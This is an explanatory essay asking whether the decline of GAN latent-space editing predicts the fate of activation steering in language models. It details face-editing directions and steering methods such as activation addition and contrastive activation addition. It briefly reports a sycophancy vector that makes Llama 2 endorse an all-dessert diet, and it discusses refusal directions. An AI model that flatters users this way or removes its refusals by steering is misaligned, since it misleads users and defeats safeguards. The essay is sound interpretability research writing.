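# What the decline of GAN latent-space editing predicts for activation steering in language models

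## Latent spaces, activations and the question of what carries over

Latent-space editing changes a picture by changing the numbers from which a neural network produces it. Between about 2015 and 2022, researchers used the technique to make a face smile, grow older or turn to one side. They took the list of numbers behind the picture, added a second list that represented the change they wanted, and ran the network again. Text prompts and editing models that follow written instructions have since replaced the technique for most of that work. Activation steering is a similar technique for language models. It adds a list of numbers to the model's internal state while the model runs, which can make the text more cheerful, for example, or make it keep returning to weddings. Given the resemblance, will other methods also replace steering for most of its uses, and if so, which uses will remain?

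### Four kinds of model, and the vectors inside them

A vector is an ordered list of numbers that can represent a point or an arrow in a space with one dimension per number. All the models compared here hold information in vectors, but in different places.

In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, a vector of random numbers goes in and an image comes out. Training involves two networks, as Haas (2023), in *Deep Generative Models for Faces and Expressions*, explains. The generator turns the random vector into an image. The discriminator receives either a real image or a generated one and outputs the probability that it is real. The two train on a single quantity, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

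min over G, max over D: E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

Here x is a real image, z a random vector, G(z) the image the generator makes from it, D the discriminator's estimate, and E an average over many samples. At the theoretical optimum, the generated images follow the same distribution as the real ones, and D is one half for every image. After training, only the generator is needed. It adds no randomness of its own, so the same vector always gives the same image.

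That input vector is the latent code, and all possible codes together form the latent space. A latent direction is a vector that one adds to latent codes to change a single attribute of the image, such as age. StyleGAN, the family of GANs used in much of the face-editing research, has two codes that can be edited, a random vector z and an intermediate vector w. A small mapping network converts z into w, and a second network builds the image from w. Unlike z, w does not have to follow a fixed bell-shaped distribution. StyleGAN's designers argued that this reduces entanglement, in which moving along one direction also changes attributes that were meant to stay fixed.

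A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses an image into a short code and a decoder that reconstructs the image from that code. Training penalises both poor reconstructions and codes that stray from a simple random distribution, so that a code picked at random from that distribution also decodes to a plausible image. Researchers edit an image by changing its code, which the encoder can produce for any photograph in one step. A standard GAN has no encoder, so editing a photograph with it first requires finding a latent code that reproduces the photograph, which is called inversion.

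A diffusion model starts from an image of pure noise and removes the noise over many steps, usually guided by a text prompt. This takes many passes through the network, while a GAN needs only one, which the essay *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned*, from about late 2022, counts in the GAN's favour. A diffusion model also has no single compact code comparable to z. Researchers can alter the starting noise, the vectors that represent the prompt, or the network's activations, which are the numbers its inner layers compute for a particular input. Haas judged in 2023 that researchers still did not understand the latent space of these models well. Work on it has continued, and *SHIFT* (2026) describes several methods that intervene on activations inside diffusion models. One of them, CASteer, adds directions to the output of the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the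 picture.

A transformer language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To write, it picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model gets from text to probabilities. The model first looks up a vector for each token. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, with some layers moving information between token positions and others processing each position separately. Each layer reads from the vectors and adds its result back to them. The running vector at each position is called the residual stream, and at any depth it equals the sum of the token's original vector and everything the earlier layers have added. It has 1,600 dimensions in GPT-2-XL, a model from 2019, and can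 have tens of thousands in large models. Whatever enters the stream stays there unless a later layer removes it, so a vector that someone adds from outside the model at a middle layer reaches all the layers after it.

A GAN computes the whole image from one latent code. A language model has a residual-stream vector at every layer and token position, and each token it generates adds another position. Someone steering it must therefore choose both which vector to add and where to add it.

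### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept can correspond to a direction became famous through arithmetic on word vectors. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) took vectors learned by a small neural language model, subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman", and got a vector very close to "queen". The difference between "man" and "woman" thus worked as a direction for gender that could be applied to another word. Their best vectors answered almost 40% of a set of grammatical analogy questions (see is to saw as return is to what?), where guessing would get a small fraction of one percent. In the same year, Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues (2013) repeated the example in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, which introduced word2vec, a way of learning such vectors with much less computation. Most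 people now associate the example with word2vec. The arithmetic works less cleanly than the example suggests. The word2vec paper's procedure discards the question's words before looking for the nearest answer, and *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies* (2016) points out that taking the nearest neighbour of the third word, with no arithmetic, sometimes gives the right answer. In *Analogies minus analogy test*, Fournier, Dupoux and Dunbar (2020) agreed that the standard test is flawed, but found by other measures that several popular sets of word vectors do encode regular relations.

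Researchers have since extended the idea from word vectors to the activations of whole networks, where it is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which networks represent all their features as directions, from a weak version, in which they represent some that way. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as the circle in which several language models arrange the days of the week. The weak version is hard to refute because it covers only some features, and it is hard to build on for the same reason, since a clean direction for one concept in one model doesn't guarantee one for another concept or model. Steering needs only the weak version, because it requires a direction only for the concept being steered.

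### Steering vectors, prompts and instructions

A steering vector is the vector that one adds to a language model's activations, usually to the residual stream, to change what the model writes. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, write the operation as

h′ = h + αv

where h is the activation vector at some layer, v the steering vector and α the steering strength, a number that sets how far to push and, by its sign, which way. The model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, stay as they were. A common recipe for v is to run the model on two contrasting groups of texts and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. In the simplest version, activation addition, a single pair of prompts can be enough.

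This family of methods has several names. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues coined "activation engineering" in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (2023), and another group proposed "representation engineering" soon afterwards. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the two as one approach, in which steering vectors are an especially prominent family. "Activation steering" is the plainest general term. "Representation engineering" better suits the wider programme of reading concepts in a model's activations as well as changing them.

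Researchers in the field have themselves drawn the comparison with image editing. Turner and colleagues named the "smile" directions of image models and the word2vec analogies as forerunners of their method. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) also trace steering to arithmetic in the latent spaces of GANs and VAEs.

Steering competes with older ways of changing a model's behavior, and Ostermann and colleagues sort these methods by what they change. Prompting changes the input by adding an instruction or a few worked examples. Fine-tuning changes the weights through further training. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a popular form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources, leaves the original weight matrices alone and trains small additions to them. Steering changes the activations, but only while someone keeps adding the vector.

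Instruction tuning is a kind of fine-tuning, but its main effect is to make prompting work better. After its first round of training, a language model continues text, so it may follow a request to summarise an article with another request. Instruction tuning trains the model further, on requests paired with suitable responses, until it carries out requests written in ordinary language. The developer does this once, and every user can then get more out of a plain sentence. Image models have gone through a comparable change. An instruction-trained image editor takes a picture and a written request and returns the altered picture. To find a direction for emotion, Zeng and colleagues needed pairs of pictures that differed in little else, and they used such an editor to make them, with requests such as "make the person happier".

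### Three meanings of decline

"The decline of GAN editing" can refer to any of three events, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

GANs lost their place as image generators. BigGAN, the largest GAN of its day, appeared in late 2018, but DALL·E, Stable Diffusion and the other systems that brought image generation to a wide public from 2021 onwards were not GANs. *GANs Didn’t Fail, They Were Abandoned* disputes the usual explanation, that GANs were unstable and would not scale, and attributes the change largely to researchers moving on to other interests. It also lists an editable latent space among the things that GANs still did better. A generator can evidently go out of use for reasons unrelated to the quality of its latent directions, and the directions then go out of use with it. The equivalent for steering would be a new kind of language model that displaced the transformer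 and had no residual stream to add steering vectors to.

Papers and careers are evidence of whether researchers stopped searching for directions, but they need careful reading because a researcher can leave GANs and continue the search in other models. Four of the five papers in Haas's thesis are on StyleGAN, and the fifth is on finding meaningful directions in a diffusion model. Anyone who counted only GAN papers would wrongly conclude that Haas had stopped looking for directions. The corresponding literature on language models is young and has grown fast. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the phrase "linear representation hypothesis" in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. These counts measure interest in the premise behind steering, though, and many of the papers don't involve steering.

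Direction editing can also decline among users, who want a picture changed and do not care how. This happens when they choose another tool, even if laboratories keep publishing about directions for years. The equivalent user of a language model is a developer who wants a support chatbot to sound warmer and can write a line in the prompt, fine-tune the model or add a steering vector.

### When a past decline predicts a new one

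Using the decline of GAN latent-space editing to predict the future of activation steering is an argument by analogy. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2013) describes a form of this argument in which we start from known similarities between two domains and infer that a further feature of one, in this case decline, is also found in the other.

A similarity between the two techniques supports the argument's conclusion only if it is relevant to that conclusion, so merely counting similarities can mislead badly. The techniques have many, including that both add a vector, scale it by a number and leave the weights alone. The encyclopedia illustrates the problem with an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", said of swans, has the same logical structure as "is congruent with", said of line segments, but we can't infer where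 to find congruent line segments from the fact that swans of the same colour tend to gather in groups.

Philosophers disagree about what "bears on" requires. Mary Hesse required a causal link, in the better-known source domain, between the shared features and the feature to be inferred. The encyclopedia describes this as too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin noted that lightning shared a dozen properties with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory and predicted that pointed metal rods would attract it, though he knew of no cause linking those properties to the attraction. Paul Bartha's more recent account requires a clear connection in the source domain, causal or not, and no critical difference in the target.

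Hesse's stricter demand is still the right one for a forecast of decline. Franklin had twelve properties shared by lightning and electricity, and he could test the analogy with a rod. The history of image editing is a single case that nobody can rerun. It can still offer a cause, but a past decline predicts a new one only where the same cause operates.

There are five possible explanations for the decline of GAN latent-space editing. Inversion may have made real photographs too hard to edit. GANs may have been unable to scale up to the full variety of images. Entanglement may have spoiled too many edits. The interface may have been too limiting, since someone has to find a direction before anyone can use it, whereas users can request a change in words without anyone preparing it first. Or models may have become so good at following instructions that few people had reason to edit their internal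 representations.

A proposed cause of the decline in GAN editing is a reason to expect a decline in steering only if it drove people away from GAN editing and also applies to language models. If entanglement did little to drive people away, side effects may still be a serious problem for steering, but the history of GANs is not evidence that they are. If inversion did drive people away but language models need no such step, it gives no reason to expect a decline in steering, though steering could still fail for a reason that didn't affect image editing. A cause may also explain only one kind of decline. For example, a limit on scale could explain why people stopped using GANs as generators without showing that anyone was unhappy with the edits.

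## How a latent direction edits an image

Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, wrote a latent-space edit as

edit(G(z)) = G(z + αn)

where z is the original code, n the direction, α the strength and G the generator. This is the steering formula h′ = h + αv with a latent code in place of an activation vector. The main methods of the period shared this step and differed in how they found n.

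### Averaging labelled codes

The simplest way to find a smile direction is to subtract the average code of faces that don't smile from the average code of faces that do. Suppose a face generator had codes of only three numbers, where real ones have had 100 or more, and that someone had sorted six of its faces by hand:

| Pair | Smiling | Not smiling | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (1.0, 0.4, −0.2) | (−0.5, 0.1, 0.0) | (1.5, 0.3, −0.2) |
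| 2 | (0.6, 0.0, 0.4) | (−0.1, −0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) |
| 3 | (0.8, −0.1, 0.1) | (−0.3, 0.1, −0.2) | (1.1, −0.2, 0.3) |
| Mean | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.3, −0.1, 0.1) | (1.1, 0.2, 0.0) |

The smile direction is (1.1, 0.2, 0.0). A seventh face, which isn't smiling, has the code (−0.4, 0.5, 0.3). With α = 1 its code becomes (0.7, 0.7, 0.3), and the generator should draw the same person smiling. With α = 0.5 the code is (0.15, 0.6, 0.3), which should give a fainter smile, and with α = −1 it is (−1.5, 0.3, 0.3), which should give a more solemn face than the original.

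The three differences in the last column disagree because any two people differ in more than their smiles. Averaging cancels most of those accidents. The 0.2 that remains in the second place may belong to smiling, or to something else that the three smiling faces happened to share, and six faces are too few to tell. (A larger sample settles the matter only if smiling doesn't go together with some other attribute in the training photographs.)

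Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015), in *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, did this by hand with DCGAN, a GAN they trained on about 350,000 cropped faces. They wanted an image equivalent of the word-vector arithmetic that leads from "king" to "queen". Results were unstable with a single example of each concept, but when they averaged the codes of three examples, the generated faces consistently matched the arithmetic. Doing the same arithmetic on pixels produced a noisy overlap of misaligned faces. They also made a "turn" vector from four averaged samples of faces looking left and right, and could turn randomly generated faces by adding fractions of it. They supported the arithmetic with a few sets of example pictures and did not count how often it failed.

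Hand-picking examples limits the method to a few attributes. Larsen, Sønderby and colleagues (2015), in *Autoencoding beyond pixels using a learned similarity metric*, used labels instead. Their dataset, CelebA, has 202,599 photographs of faces with 40 yes-or-no labels each, such as "eyeglasses" and "bangs". Their model combined a VAE with a GAN, so it had an encoder. They trained it on the pictures alone, then used the labels to compute a vector for each attribute by subtracting the average code of faces without it from the average code of faces with it. When they added the vector for bangs to a face, the new hair matched the colour and texture of the old.

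White (2016), in *Sampling Generative Networks*, used the same method to compute a smile vector and set up a Twitter account that automatically added or removed smiles in pictures. He also showed that some directions can be found without human labels. For a blur vector, he blurred a large set of photographs with a filter, encoded the blurred and original versions, and subtracted the mean of the original codes from the mean of the blurred ones. Subtracting this vector from a picture's code sharpened the picture, which was useful because VAEs tend to produce blurry images.

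White measured how good such vectors were by using them as classifiers. The test multiplies each entry of a face's code by the matching entry of the attribute vector and adds the products. If this total, the dot product, is high enough, the face is classified as having the attribute. The seventh face above scores −0.34 before the edit and 0.91 after it. Over the 40 CelebA attributes, the test was right 86% of the time on average with the codes of a VAE and 84% with those of a GAN that had an encoder, while the best of the purpose-built classifiers reached 87%. These averages make the vectors look better than they are, because for a rare attribute such as baldness, a classifier that always answers no is also nearly always right. Smiling is a fairer test because 48% of the people in CelebA smile. For that attribute, the VAE vector was right 87% of the time and the GAN vector 68%, compared with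 88% to 92% for the purpose-built classifiers.

### The boundary of a classifier

A direction can also come from a classifier that works on latent codes. If a flat boundary separates the codes of smiling faces from the others, the shortest way across it is at right angles to it, along a vector that mathematicians call the boundary's normal. Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, built their method, InterFaceGAN, on this idea. With a normal n of length one and a boundary through the origin, the signed distance of a code z from the boundary is the dot product n·z. They assumed that an attribute's score, such as how much a face smiles, is proportional to that distance:

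score(G(z)) = λ(n·z)

Moving the code from z to z + αn increases the distance by α, because n·n = 1. The score should then increase by λα for any starting face.

To find the boundaries, Shen and colleagues generated 500,000 random faces with Progressive GAN, the predecessor of StyleGAN, and had a separate network score them for pose, smile, age, gender and eyeglasses. Because that network was unreliable on ambiguous cases such as middle-aged faces, they kept only the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces for each attribute. They then fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that draws a flat boundary with the widest possible margin, to the latent codes of 70% of these 20,000 faces and tested it on the other 30%.

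Accuracy on those test faces ranged from 95.6% for eyeglasses to 100% for pose. On the 480,000 faces that had been left out, it ranged from 75.3% for age to 90.3% for pose. The test faces were all clear-cut cases, whereas the left-out faces included every ambiguous one, some of which the scoring network had mislabeled, so the true accuracy probably lies between the two sets of figures. Either way, a flat boundary separated each attribute much better than chance, as the method requires. But accuracy doesn't show that moving a face across a boundary changes only that attribute, which Shen and colleagues judged by looking at the pictures.

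Edits worked well near the boundary, but once a code was more than about 5 units away, the face no longer looked like the same person. In a space of 512 dimensions, the probability that a random code lies that far out is below one in a million, so the generator had had practically no training there. Within the normal range, the method could produce faces that were rare in the training data, such as ones turned far to the side. It also worked for attributes other than facial features. The group labelled 4,000 badly generated faces by hand, fitted a boundary in the same way, and used its normal to repair visible defects.

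### StyleGAN's latent spaces

Most later work edited StyleGAN's intermediate code w instead of the random code z. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN. An eight-layer mapping network converts z to w, and both codes have 512 numbers. The synthesis network, which draws the picture, starts from a small block of numbers that is the same for every image, and w adjusts the result at each of 18 layers, from coarse to fine. A layer's output consists of many channels, each a grid of numbers covering the picture. The layer rescales every channel to a standard average and spread, then multiplies and shifts it by amounts computed from w, which the paper calls styles. The early layers control features such as pose and face shape, and the last ones mainly control colour and fine texture. StyleGAN also adds random noise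 at each layer, whereas a GAN's only randomness is usually its input code. The noise affects only details such as the placement of single hairs, and an editor can hold it fixed.

An editor could intervene at several points along this route, and each has its own space. The sizes here are those that Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020), in *StyleSpace Analysis*, give for StyleGAN2, the second version, at a resolution of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels:

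| Space | What a code in it consists of | Numbers in a code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z | the random input vector | 512 |
| W | the mapping network's output, which all layers share | 512 |
| W+ | a separate w for each of the 18 layers | 9,216 |
| S, or StyleSpace | the style values of every channel in every layer | 9,088 |

Karras and colleagues argued that Z must be a poor place to edit. Suppose the training photographs include no men with long hair. During training, the random codes come from a fixed distribution that leaves no gaps in Z, and every code must yield a face that could pass for a training photograph. No part of Z can then represent long-haired men, so the regions for the other combinations of sex and hair length have to spread and fill that space. This bends the paths along which only hair length changes. The edit z + αn moves in a straight line, so it leaves such a path and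 changes something else as well. W doesn't have to follow a fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap where the missing combination would be and keep the paths straight.

They tested the claim with two measures. Perceptual path length estimates how abruptly the picture changes as a code moves from one random point to another:

path length = E[d(G(p(t)), G(p(t + ε))) / ε²]

Here p(t) is the point a fraction t of the way between the two codes, and ε is a step of one ten-thousandth. d is the difference between two images as measured by a network fitted to human judgements of similarity, and E is the average over 100,000 samples. The result is higher if features that neither end image has appear and disappear along the path. The path is a straight line in W but an arc in Z because, as White had pointed out, a straight line in Z passes through regions that the generator was barely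 trained on. Nearly all random vectors from a bell-shaped distribution in 100 dimensions have a length close to 10, but the midpoint of a straight line between two of them has a length of about 7.

The other measure, linear separability, comes closer to what editing needs. For each of 40 attributes, Karras and colleagues generated 200,000 images, labelled them with a classifier, dropped the half it was least confident about, and fitted a flat boundary to the codes of the rest. They then calculated how uncertain an image's label remained once they knew which side of the boundary its code was on. They combined the results into a score that is 1 if every boundary is perfect and rises as the boundaries get worse.

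The cleanest comparison between the two spaces comes from a generator of the older type to which they had added the mapping network, since the same network then has both a Z and a W:

| Generator and space | Path length | Separability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Older type, no mapping network, Z | 412.0 | 10.78 |
| Older type with mapping network, Z | 896.2 | 170.29 |
| Older type with mapping network, W | 324.5 | 6.52 |
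| Full StyleGAN, W | 234.0 | 3.79 |

W is far better than Z within the same generator, but much of the gap arises because the mapping network makes Z worse. The first row is the fair comparison for someone who had been editing in the Z of an ordinary GAN. Compared with that row, the mapping network alone shortens the path by about a fifth, and the rest of the StyleGAN design shortens it further.

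Wu and colleagues also compared the spaces by drawing 500,000 random codes, using classifiers to label the resulting faces for 31 attributes, and measuring how close each number in a code comes to capturing at most one attribute. On this measure, where 1 is perfect, Z scored 0.31, W 0.54 and S 0.75. In a separate test on other images, W+ scored 0.54 and S 0.63. The measure puts Z at a disadvantage because it looks at coordinates one at a time. The random distribution in Z is the same in every direction, so nothing in training makes its coordinates more meaningful than any other set of axes, and a direction that mixes many coordinates may still edit well.

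The edited images were consistent with the measurements. When Shen and colleagues edited StyleGAN faces to look older, steps in W gave better results than steps in Z, especially when the steps were long. Much of the difference disappeared when they removed the eyeglasses component from the Z direction.

### Directions without labels

Averages and boundaries both require choosing an attribute and then obtaining labels for it. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) instead computed directions first and then looked at what each one did.

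Their tool was principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to it, and so on. For StyleGAN, they drew a million random vectors z, ran them through the mapping network, and applied the analysis to the resulting million codes w. Each component then became a slider. If V is the matrix with the components as its columns and x lists the slider positions, the edited code is

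w′ = w + Vx

and the synthesis network draws the new picture. BigGAN, which can draw many kinds of object, needed a detour because it has no w, and its random codes have no direction of greatest variation. There, Härkönen and colleagues analysed the activations of the network's first linear layer and used regression to find the directions in z that best matched the components.

In the face model, the first 100 of the 512 components accounted for 85% of the variation. In every model Härkönen and colleagues examined, only the first 20 or so components made large changes to viewpoint and geometry, and the later ones controlled appearance and detail. Some components changed several attributes at once. One of the strongest both turned the head and changed the person's apparent gender. They could often reduce this mixing by applying a component to only some layers. When they fed the changed code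 to the first three layers and the original code to the rest, the head still turned, but the apparent gender changed much less. Another component, restricted to two middle layers, controlled hair colour. Someone still had to find these combinations by trying sliders and layer ranges, and then name them.

Shen and Zhou dispensed even with the sampling. Their method, SeFa, reads directions from the generator's weights. The first thing a generator does with a code is to multiply it by a matrix of weights A and add a constant vector b, so that y = Az + b. If one adds αn to the code, the result is

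A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

A direction for which An is zero has no effect at all, and Shen and Zhou reasoned that the directions with the largest effect on y should be the ones that matter in the picture. They looked for the vector n of length one that makes ‖An‖², the squared length of An, as large as possible. The solutions satisfy

AᵀAn = λn

which makes them the eigenvectors of the matrix AᵀA, and λ equals ‖An‖², so the largest values of λ mark the strongest directions. To take a tiny case, if A multiplies the first number of a code by 3 and the second by 0.5, a step along the first axis moves y six times as far as an equal step along the second, and SeFa ranks the first axis higher. In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns a code into styles, and one can stack the matrices of several layers to find directions for all of them together. The calculation took less than a second per model. *OptGAN*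 (2022) points out that the result is close to a principal component analysis of the weights, where GANSpace analyses sampled codes.

To compare the methods, Shen and Zhou moved 2,000 random faces along each direction and had an attribute classifier score them before and after. On Progressive GAN, InterFaceGAN's pose direction raised the pose score by 0.53 and SeFa's raised it by 0.51. The figures were 0.59 and 0.55 for gender, but 0.50 and 0.34 for age, and SeFa found no direction for eyeglasses. Glasses change too little of the picture to count among the largest variations, which shows a weakness in the method's reasoning, since a change that people care about need not have a large effect on y. SeFa did find directions for hair style and brightness, which InterFaceGAN lacked because there were no ready-made classifiers for them. In the same kind of test on StyleGAN, SeFa scored 0.38 and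 GANSpace scored 0.33, and people who compared 2,000 edits preferred SeFa's in 59% of cases.

### Single style channels

Wu and colleagues went down to the smallest control that StyleGAN2 offers, the one style value that sets the strength of one channel in one layer. To find the channels for an attribute, they collected a few pictures that had it, such as faces with grey hair. They expressed each style value in these pictures as a deviation from the average over all generated images, in units of the channel's usual spread. They then ranked the channels by

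θ = |μ| / σ

where μ is a channel's mean deviation over the example pictures and σ the spread of those deviations. A high θ means that the examples differ from the average in this channel, and that they do so consistently. An edit consists of changing that one number, so in the terms of the general formula n has a single non-zero entry.

Using 1,000 examples for each of 26 facial attributes, they checked the 30 top-ranked channels by eye and found a clean single-channel control for 16 attributes, including smiling, lipstick, bangs and eyeglasses. For 14 of these, the channel ranked first was a correct one. No single channel controlled "young", but separate channels controlled wrinkles, grey hair and glasses, so changing a person's apparent age required combining several. In tests on sideburns, smiles and grey hair, a search using only 20 examples ranked a correct channel in the top five more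 than 92% of the time, provided that it covered only channels acting on the relevant part of the face. InterFaceGAN needed about 10,000 examples with the attribute and 10,000 without.

The single channels were also more precise. Wu and colleagues used each method to push faces towards a different gender, grey hair or lipstick by the same amount, as measured by a classifier for that attribute, and then measured how much the other attributes changed. On average, they changed less with single channels than with GANSpace or InterFaceGAN, for all three edits and at every strength tested.

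### What made the method attractive

By 2020, a researcher with a trained StyleGAN could find its principal components, and with them a set of working edits, in two minutes on a good desktop computer. Training the generator itself took about a week on a machine with eight graphics processors. The edits left its weights unchanged. Earlier systems for editing faces had required a new model, trained for the purpose with labels or a special design, and Shen and colleagues noted in 2019 that these systems' images were far behind those of Progressive GAN and StyleGAN in resolution and quality. Researchers who edited by direction got the full quality of the best generator available. Each edit took only one pass through the network, so a user could drag a slider and watch the face change.

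The slider was useful because α can take any value, so a user could stop at exactly the smile they wanted. The useful range varied widely between directions. Härkönen and colleagues measured their sliders in standard deviations, and most of the first ten or so components gave unrealistic pictures beyond 2 in either direction, while one for the roundness of the face could work well as far as 20. Gradual changes were also useful for measurement. *Image Counterfactual Sensitivity Analysis for Detecting Unintended Bias* (2019) describes a way to test face classifiers by generating versions of a face in which one attribute gradually increases or decreases and checking whether the classifier's answer changes.

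Once found, a direction also worked on new images. This is because the added term in SeFa's equation, αAn, does not contain z, so the output of the network's first step shifts by the same amount for every image. BigGAN's zoom component zoomed in on every class of object that Härkönen and colleagues tried. People could therefore save directions, name them and share them. They could also use them to generate training data. *InterFaceGAN* (Shen, Yang and colleagues, 2020) generated pairs of faces before and after an edit, then trained a separate network on them to make the same change directly to a photograph's pixels.

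The same shift can have different effects on different images because the later layers of the generator are not linear. One direction from Härkönen and colleagues added wrinkles to adult faces but did almost nothing to a child's. Real photographs also had to be inverted before they could be edited. Each new kind of edit began with a search for labels, example pictures or a slider that happened to produce it, until StyleCLIP let users start from a description in words in 2021.

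## How an added vector steers a language model

Turner and colleagues first described activation addition in a blog post in May 2023. They worked on GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers, and made one of their steering vectors from the words "Love" and "Hate".

GPT-2-XL tends to continue the prompt "I hate you because" with an insult. To change that, the group ran the model on "Love" and recorded the residual stream as it entered layer 6. They did the same with "Hate" and subtracted the second recording from the first:

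v = h₆(Love) − h₆(Hate)

Here h₆ is the residual stream on entry to layer 6. They then ran the model a third time, on the prompt itself. The early layers processed it as usual, the group's code added five times the difference, and the remaining layers worked on the sum:

h₆′ = h₆(I hate you because) + 5v

The model now continued the sentence with a declaration of love. That example was the best of 30 tries, and the group picked each later example in the post from three tries.

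A recording contains one vector per token position, and so does v. GPT-2-XL reads "Hate" as two tokens, "H" and "ate", so the group put a space after "Love" to make the recordings equally long. The additions then lined up with the prompt as follows:

| Position | Token in the prompt | What the code adds at layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | marker for the start of a text | nothing, because the two recordings cancel |
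| 1 | I | 5 × ("Love" − "H") |
| 2 | hate | 5 × (space − "ate") |
| 3 | you | nothing |
| 4 | because | nothing |

The two recordings cancel at position 0 because both begin with the same marker and each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Nothing is added at "because", where the model chooses its next word, but the layers from 6 onwards carry the effect there from earlier positions.

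### Choosing a layer and a strength

Another of the group's vectors was "I talk about weddings constantly" minus "I do not talk about weddings constantly". Adding it at layer 20 with a strength of 4 made the model continue "I went up to my friend and said" with a conversation about weddings. At a strength of 100, the sentences became incoherent. However, "Anger" minus "Calm", added at the same layer, still produced readable text at a strength of 2,000.

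A commenter explained that such a huge number could be harmless because each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before using it. Once the added vector is much larger than everything else at a position, increasing it further hardly changes the layer's input there, and the other positions keep their own content. The group could not explain why 100 was too much for the wedding vector.

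Even at an ordinary strength of 10, which worked well, the anger vector was nearly ten times as long as the activations it was added to. Adding a random vector of that length also changed the text, but left it about as coherent as before and not obviously angrier. GPT-2-XL evidently tolerates a good deal of noise, and an added vector has a predictable effect only if its direction is meaningful.

The choice of layer involves a trade-off between the strength of the steering and damage to unrelated predictions. When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector at different layers, wedding words appeared most often with layer 6, in more than 90% of the texts, compared with about 2% without steering. In the blog post, they had also tested how well the steered model predicted existing sentences. Adding the vector before layer 9 made the model worse at predicting sentences about the shipping industry.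 At layers 10 to 17, the vector improved predictions of sentences about weddings without worsening predictions of those about shipping.

Activation addition does more than add an extra word to the prompt, because much of the steering effect comes from the model's own processing of the word. To test this, the group took the vectors that the model looks up for "Anger" and "Calm" before any layer has processed them, and added their difference at layer 20. The text was not noticeably angrier. A difference recorded after the first two layers worked better, especially when scaled up to the usual vector's size, but still not as well as one recorded at layer 20.

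The group spent about an hour looking for a vector that would make GPT-2-XL write French and did not find one. They also tried to make the model follow every mention of the word "goose" with a special phrase, but got gibberish. Their vectors could make the model bring up a subject whatever the prompt was about, but could not make it follow a conditional instruction.

### Averages over many pairs

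The difference from a single pair of prompts includes everything that distinguishes those two prompts. Radford and colleagues had the same problem with faces, so they averaged three examples of each concept. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) averaged the differences from hundreds of pairs.

Their pairs were multiple-choice questions. One asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with yes as answer A and no as answer B. They ran the model on the question followed by "A" and again on the same question followed by "B", and recorded the activations at the letter. The steering vector is the mean difference:

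v = (1/N) Σ [a(q, c₊) − a(q, c₋)]

Here N is the number of questions, q is a question, c₊ is the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, c₋ is the other letter, and a is the activation at the chosen layer. Both terms in the subtraction use the same question, so its content largely cancels. The letters also affect the activations, and this effect cancels across questions only if the answer that shows the behaviour is A about as often as B.

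"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" tests every layer of Llama 2 7B Chat, a model with 7 billion parameters, and reports the largest effects around layer 13. Plots of the activations suggest why steering had less effect at earlier layers. For questions about refusing requests, the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped at layer 9 and separated at layer 10, about a third of the way through the model. Steering also changed the model's answers to open-ended questions. Asked about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea with twice the sycophancy vector added, and objected on health grounds with the vector subtracted.

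The formula is the same as for the smile vector, but the pairs are better matched than photographs of different people. White's blur vector is a closer counterpart because it was made from two versions of the same photographs. Researchers can write similarly matched pairs of text for almost any behaviour.

*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) objects that this method adds the same vector however much of the behaviour the model already shows, so the strength alone does not determine the result. Smile vectors have the same weakness, since a step that gives a solemn face a faint smile may make a broad grin look unrealistic. Someone editing a picture can see this and reduce the strength, but a developer who steers a chatbot usually has to fix the strength before knowing what people will ask it.

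### Principal components

In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou, Phan and colleagues focused more on locating a concept in the activations, which they called reading, than on steering, which they treated as one form of control that reading makes possible. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, still divides the field into reading and control.

Their basic method borrows its outline from brain imaging, where researchers show people contrasting stimuli and compare the scans. They put each text into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of a concept, such as honesty, in it. For processes such as lying, they used pairs of instructions instead, one that called for the process and one that did not. They recorded the activations and looked for the direction along which the recordings differed most. If dᵢ is the difference between the two activations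 in pair i, that direction is, in outline, the vector u of length one that maximises

Σ (u·dᵢ)²

This direction is the first principal component of the differences. The calculation needs no labels, and Zou and colleagues found that even texts written by the model itself could serve as stimuli. However, u and −u fit the differences equally well, so someone has to check which of the two corresponds to honesty before adding it.

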